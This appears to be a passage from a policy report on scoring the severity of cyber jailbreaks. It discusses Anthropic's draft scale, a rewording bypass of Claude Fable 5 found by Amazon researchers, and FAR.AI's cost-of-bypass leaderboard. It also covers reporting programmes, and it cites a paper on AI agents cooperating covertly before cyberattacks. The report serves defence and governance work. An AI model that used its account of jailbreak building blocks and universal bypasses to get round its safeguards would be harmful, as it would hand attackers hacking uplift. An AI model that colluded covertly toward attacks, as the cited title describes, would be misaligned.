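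Capability gain depends on the attacker's hacking skill, while ease of weaponization depends on their skill with language models. If a prompting specialist needs a week to get a bypass working, but it then produces exploits that would impress a professional hacker, the bypass scores high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

The assessor first scores capability gain from 0 to 4. If the score is 0, the scoring stops and the bypass is rated CJS-0. Otherwise, the assessor adds the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level. The assessor may raise that level if the formula seems to underestimate the danger, but may not lower it.

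Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise the level. The bypass may have produced something serious enough to need its own response, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software. The developer may have no way to block the technique soon. Or the bypass may be much worse when combined with another that the developer hasn't fixed.

Stopping at zero prevents a harmless bypass from getting a high rating. Suppose somebody posts online a one-line bypass that works on every kind of request but gets the model to find only flaws that free scanners already report. Without the rule, the bypass would score high on breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability.

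### The same behaviour, rated in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates the scale by rating three versions of its Log4Shell thought experiment, in which the model does essentially the same thing each time. Two are set in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes nothing else could have found the flaw, and they get the more severe ratings. In the third, somebody bypasses a present-day model. The baseline is higher by then, so the capability gain is 0 and the bypass is rated CJS-0.

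The example also shows why an assessor may need to raise the severity level. If a bypass in 2021 had worked only on Log4Shell, its breadth score would have been 0 because it applied to a single vulnerability, even though that vulnerability would have let an attacker into an enormous number of systems. The total score would probably have understated the danger, so an assessor could have raised the level under the exception for critical flaws in widely used software.

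A CJS rating needs a date, like any finding of uplift, because its inputs change. Capability gain tends to fall over time, but discoverability tends to rise as a technique spreads. A secret bypass could become more serious within hours if somebody posts it online. The rule against lowering a level shouldn't stop anyone from rating a bypass again later, because the Log4Shell example ends with a lower rating.

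### Where the Fable 5 finding would fall

We can use public accounts to estimate how the bypass found by Amazon's researchers would score. The first two columns below draw on descriptions by Anthropic and Moussouris, and the last is inference.

| Axis | Public evidence | Likely score (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models found the same flaws and produced the same exploit demonstration | 0 |
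| Breadth | The technique worked on several known and planted flaws, but only for reviewing code and writing test scripts | Low, but above 0 |
| Ease of weaponization | The rewording was simple, but the researchers needed several manual steps to get working scripts | Middling |
| Discoverability | Amazon reported the bypass privately, but programmers ask models to fix code every day, and the press soon described the technique | Low at first on a strict reading, high within days |

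On this reading, the capability gain is 0, so the finding is rated CJS-0 regardless of the other scores. That fits Anthropic's description of the bypass as minor.

However, the result depends heavily on whether capability gain is scored 0 or 1. In its 30 June outline, which Resilient Cyber quotes, Anthropic wrote that capability gain would be "low" if weaker models could reach the same capability. An assessor who takes "low" to mean 1 instead of 0 has to add the other three scores, and a widely known technique that is easy to use could then score well above CJS-0. A clearer rule for choosing between 0 and 1 would make the scale much more reliable.

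The scale also wouldn't have settled the main disagreement in June. Anthropic would have scored the output that Amazon obtained, while officials, who judged the bypass by the model behind the safeguards, might have given capability gain a 4. Anthropic's draft defines that axis by how far "a single successful jailbreak" takes an attacker, which favours scoring the output. Testing only easy tasks can miss a large uplift, so an assessor should report which tasks the testers tried along with the score.

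### Adding unlike quantities

It may seem odd to add capability gain to discoverability, since they measure completely different things. But adding can make sense if each score works like a logarithm, with every extra point multiplying the risk by some factor k. For total scores of g, b, e and d on the four axes,

risk = k^g × k^b × k^e × k^d = k^(g + b + e + d)

Adding the scores is then the same as multiplying the risks, which fits Anthropic's description of the levels as exponential. It also explains why the scale needs a separate rule for zero capability gain. A score of 0 multiplies the risk by k^0, which is 1, so the other scores still count in full when they should be cancelled.

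The formula assumes that a point on any axis multiplies the risk by the same amount, which may well be false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each point of capability gain multiplies the risk by 10 and each point on any other axis doubles it. One bypass scores 4 for capability gain and 1 on each of the other axes. Another scores 1 for capability gain and 2 on each of the others. Both total 7, but the risks are

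10^4 × 2^3 = 80,000 and 10^1 × 2^6 = 640

The first bypass is 125 times as dangerous as the second, but both get the same provisional level. An assessor could raise the first one's level, although the rating would then depend on judgement in the kind of case where people are most likely to disagree. Publishing the four scores next to the level would at least let readers see the difference.

An earlier scoring system from 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI models, rates a bypass by how many companies' models it works on, how many subjects an attacker can apply it to, and how closely the output matches what the attacker wanted. Counting affected companies is useful because several developers may need to fix the same problem. But the system doesn't compare the output with a baseline, so a bypass that produces detailed but widely available information could score high.

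### Whether different assessors would agree

A severity scale is of little use if a developer and a government apply it to the same bypass and get different levels. Anthropic's draft includes no measurements of how often independent assessors agree, so the best evidence comes from other scales.

*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) tested a scale for rating harmful actions by AI agents. Three AI judges read records of the agents' actions, and each gave the correct level more than 85% of the time. They also agreed closely with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.91 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance).

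Even so, all three judges made the same serious mistake. Whenever an agent took a harmful action and then made it worse with a later step, they rated it level 4 instead of level 6. They identified the worst single action but missed how the steps combined. They also tended to rate harmless actions too high, for example by mistaking an ordinary message to an outside system for an attack.

High agreement can therefore hide an error that every assessor shares. This matters for hacking because vulnerability chains are among the most dangerous things a bypass can expose. If CJS assessors have the same blind spot, they might rate each flaw in a chain correctly and still rate the whole chain too low.

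Detailed scoring procedures seem to help. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six automated methods for deciding whether a bypass had succeeded, using two sets of answers labelled by humans. Even with the same underlying AI judge, the methods differed in how well they matched the human labels, and more structured procedures could match them more reliably. But estimating how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools is harder than deciding whether it succeeded, so CJS assessors may well disagree more.

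CJS does avoid one source of disagreement, because unlike the ratings that Oathout and colleagues proposed, it ignores how hostile the user's request was.

Anthropic could run a fairly simple test of whether different groups score bypass reports consistently. It could give the same 30 reports to its own staff, a competitor's staff and government testers, have each group score them separately, and publish how often the groups agreed on each axis. The results for capability gain would be the most interesting, because a score of 0 on that axis ends the scoring.

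### When developers rate bypasses of their own models

Developers benefit from low severity ratings. Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave point out in AI Frontiers that companies like to advertise how well their models withstand attacks, so a severe rating damages their reputation. Most developers also use criteria that outsiders can't see, and one company's most serious finding "might barely raise an eyebrow" at another. Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers. In his experience, developers listen to reports but dispute the severity, set their own deadlines for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act.

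Barton-Cooper and Gleave support Anthropic's scale and want every developer to publish its criteria in enough detail for an outside expert to apply them. Researchers could then appeal a rating to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only with a senior manager's approval, and the decision would appear in published statistics. FAR.AI might get more work if outside assessment increased, but the conflict of interest Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe is real.

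Developers are still well placed to assess a bypass because they have the unrestricted model, the records of how people have used it and the staff to run a baseline test quickly. An outsider may have only a few screenshots. Governments and competitors also have interests of their own, as the June dispute showed. So it makes sense for the developer to do the first assessment and for someone else to check it.

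The floor rule gives only limited protection. It stops a developer from calculating a CJS-3 and then arguing it down to CJS-1, but a developer that wanted a low rating could still choose low scores on the axes. A capability gain of 0 would end the process immediately, so that score in particular needs an outside check.

Resilient Cyber compares the arrangement to software companies running their own vulnerability scoring systems. It would prefer that an independent body maintain the scale, such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used security guidance. OWASP is already developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which covers bypasses and other problems, such as tampered training data. The article's author is a founding member of that project, along with people from NIST, the National Security Agency, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic.

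Ferreira reports that the Frontier Model Forum's November framework grades bypasses by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble capability gain, breadth and ease of weaponization in Anthropic's July draft. Ferreira's headline omits discoverability, but that is only weak evidence that the Forum dropped it. The Forum's framework depends less on one company than Anthropic's draft does, and may make ratings easier to compare between companies. But the Forum's members develop the models whose refusals people bypass, so the conflict of interest remains.

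### Lessons from rating software flaws

Anthropic modelled its scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Software makers, security teams and regulators have used CVSS as a common language for nearly two decades. But organisations also started using the score alone to decide what to fix first, and Resilient Cyber cites research that found this worked no better than picking flaws at random.

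A CVSS score describes how bad a flaw could be. Security teams also need to know whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, whether the affected computer is reachable from the internet and what would happen if someone broke in. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has replaced deadlines based on CVSS with a decision procedure that considers these facts. Another system, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Version 3 can give organisations the same protection as a CVSS-based strategy with about an eighth of the work.

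CJS avoids part of this problem because ease of weaponization and discoverability roughly indicate how soon attackers might use a bypass. However, they don't show whether anyone has already used it. A developer that catches a criminal group using a CJS-1 bypass may need to deal with it before a CJS-3 bypass that only a trusted researcher knows about.

Resilient Cyber also argues that severity depends on what the bypassed model can access. Suppose the dental clinic uses one AI model to answer patients' questions and another, with an administrator's password, to maintain its server. The same bypass could produce a rude answer from the first and expose every patient record through the second.

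This objection is stronger for the clinic than for the model's developer. Thousands of organisations each have to decide when to repair a flaw in their software, and their circumstances differ. A developer can often block a bypass for all its customers at once, so it can decide which bypass to fix first without knowing about each customer's server. The clinic does need to know about its own server, and it can't get that information from the developer's rating.

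### How much it costs to find a bypass

FAR.AI's leaderboard, launched in July 2026, measures the attacker's effort in dollars. FAR.AI collected 67 building blocks for bypasses, such as role-play and text encodings, mostly from public sources. These building blocks combine in more than 100 million ways. The testers tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 put together by experts on four leading models.

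FAR.AI calls a bypass universal if it works on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five fields. One field is hacking, and the others concern chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, and explosive weapons. *AI Security Leaderboard* gives these results for the week of 13 July:

| Model | Universal bypasses among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
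|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

About one in 16 random combinations was a universal bypass of Grok 4.5, compared with more than three in four of the experts' combinations. Finding a universal bypass limited to hacking cost only $24 on Grok 4.5.

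FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, makes the $58 figure sound a little worse than it is. It describes $58 as enough to develop an attack that got harmful information in every field tested. But the technical report counts a bypass even if it works in only one field, and most of the bypasses found by random search worked in just one.

The results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol show that their safeguards can withstand many common techniques, but not that they are impossible to bypass. FAR.AI left out attacks that learn from the model's responses, such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking, and AISI's testers found universal bypasses of GPT-5.6. $14,000 also isn't much money for a government or a successful ransomware gang.

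The price of a bypass also doesn't show how much hacking capability it exposes. FAR.AI counts a bypass as successful when the model gives usable help with harmful requests, without comparing that help to what attackers could get elsewhere. Its results are therefore useful for rating breadth and discoverability on the CJS scale, but provide almost no evidence about capability gain.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model costs $24 to bypass and solves 40 of 100 hacking tasks. A downloadable model can already solve all 40, so the bypass gives attackers nothing new. A second model costs $14,000 to bypass and solves 90 tasks, including 20 that nothing else available can solve. Attackers would pay $700 for each of those 20, which could be a bargain. A model at the top of a safeguards leaderboard could therefore still be the one whose bypass matters most.

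One company's weak safeguards could make bypasses of its competitors' models look less serious. If anyone can bypass Grok 4.5 for $24, an assessor could reasonably treat its hacking skills as available to attackers and include them in the baseline. A bypass of Fable 5 that exposes only those skills would then provide little or no capability gain.

### Reporting a bypass

A developer can rate only the bypasses it hears about. According to AI Frontiers, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a definite way to report one in August 2026. Anthropic's programme for cyber bypasses of Fable 5 is the most open. Anyone can report a bypass without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies about it, and publish the findings once they agree on the timing with Anthropic. But the programme doesn't pay, so a researcher who wants money for months of work may look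 elsewhere.

For bypasses involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, both companies run paid programmes that researchers have to be accepted into. Participants must sign confidentiality agreements that can stop them from discussing a bypass even after the company has fixed it. These terms may prevent researchers from warning a second company whose model has the same weakness. Secrecy makes sense while a dangerous bypass still works, but is harder to justify once the bypass has stopped working.

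Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (the maker of Grok) exclude bypasses from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google has argued that fixing bypasses takes long-term work across several disciplines, so it relies on the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found no way to describe a technique or to learn whether anyone had acted on it. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal bypass that had produced instructions for building a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

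The two models that FAR.AI bypassed most cheaply, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, come from companies on that list. Poor reporting channels may not have caused the weak safeguards, since a company that cares little about bypasses would probably neglect both. Either way, outside researchers have the most trouble reporting problems to the companies whose models had the most problems in FAR.AI's tests.

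Companies may also have a legal reason to ignore reports. If someone later uses a bypass to cause harm, a written record that the company knew about it could help victims sue. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest an independent clearinghouse that would accept reports, rate them by a common standard, warn every affected developer and government body at once, and allow publication after a fixed period. It would resemble the CERT Coordination Center, which has done this kind of work for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models to that centre.

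A clearinghouse would make it much harder for one company to hide a serious finding. But its collection of working bypasses would make it an obvious target for criminals and spies, and it would work only if developers cooperated. They have some experience of this, because the Frontier Model Forum arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members in March 2025. The Forum's *Publications* also lists a brief on incident reporting and response from 12 May 2026, a month before the government shut down Fable 5.

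### Deciding what to do

After a high rating, a developer could block the technique, suspend the accounts that used it, restrict access to certain features, or warn the makers of vulnerable software instead of withdrawing the model. Each option also has drawbacks for legitimate users. Withdrawing the model would usually be excessive for a narrow bypass that a new classifier can block within days, but it might be the only safe choice for a universal bypass that lets beginners run complete attacks and has no foreseeable fix.

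Responders also need time to check the rating. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the June order as a response to Anthropic's failure to fix the bypass immediately and disable access to the model. With an agreed scale, Anthropic and the government could have concentrated on testing one score, capability gain. Officials might still have wanted the model offline during the testing, but they could have made the shutdown temporary and specified which test result would end it.

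In August, the White House announced its own framework for evaluating frontier AI capabilities but chose not to release it publicly, according to *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Keeping some test questions secret is sensible, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass. There is much less reason to keep the general rules secret, such as which baseline the government uses and what result would lead it to restrict a model. Without knowing those rules, researchers who find a bypass can't tell whether the government would treat it as CJS-0 or as grounds for another shutdown.
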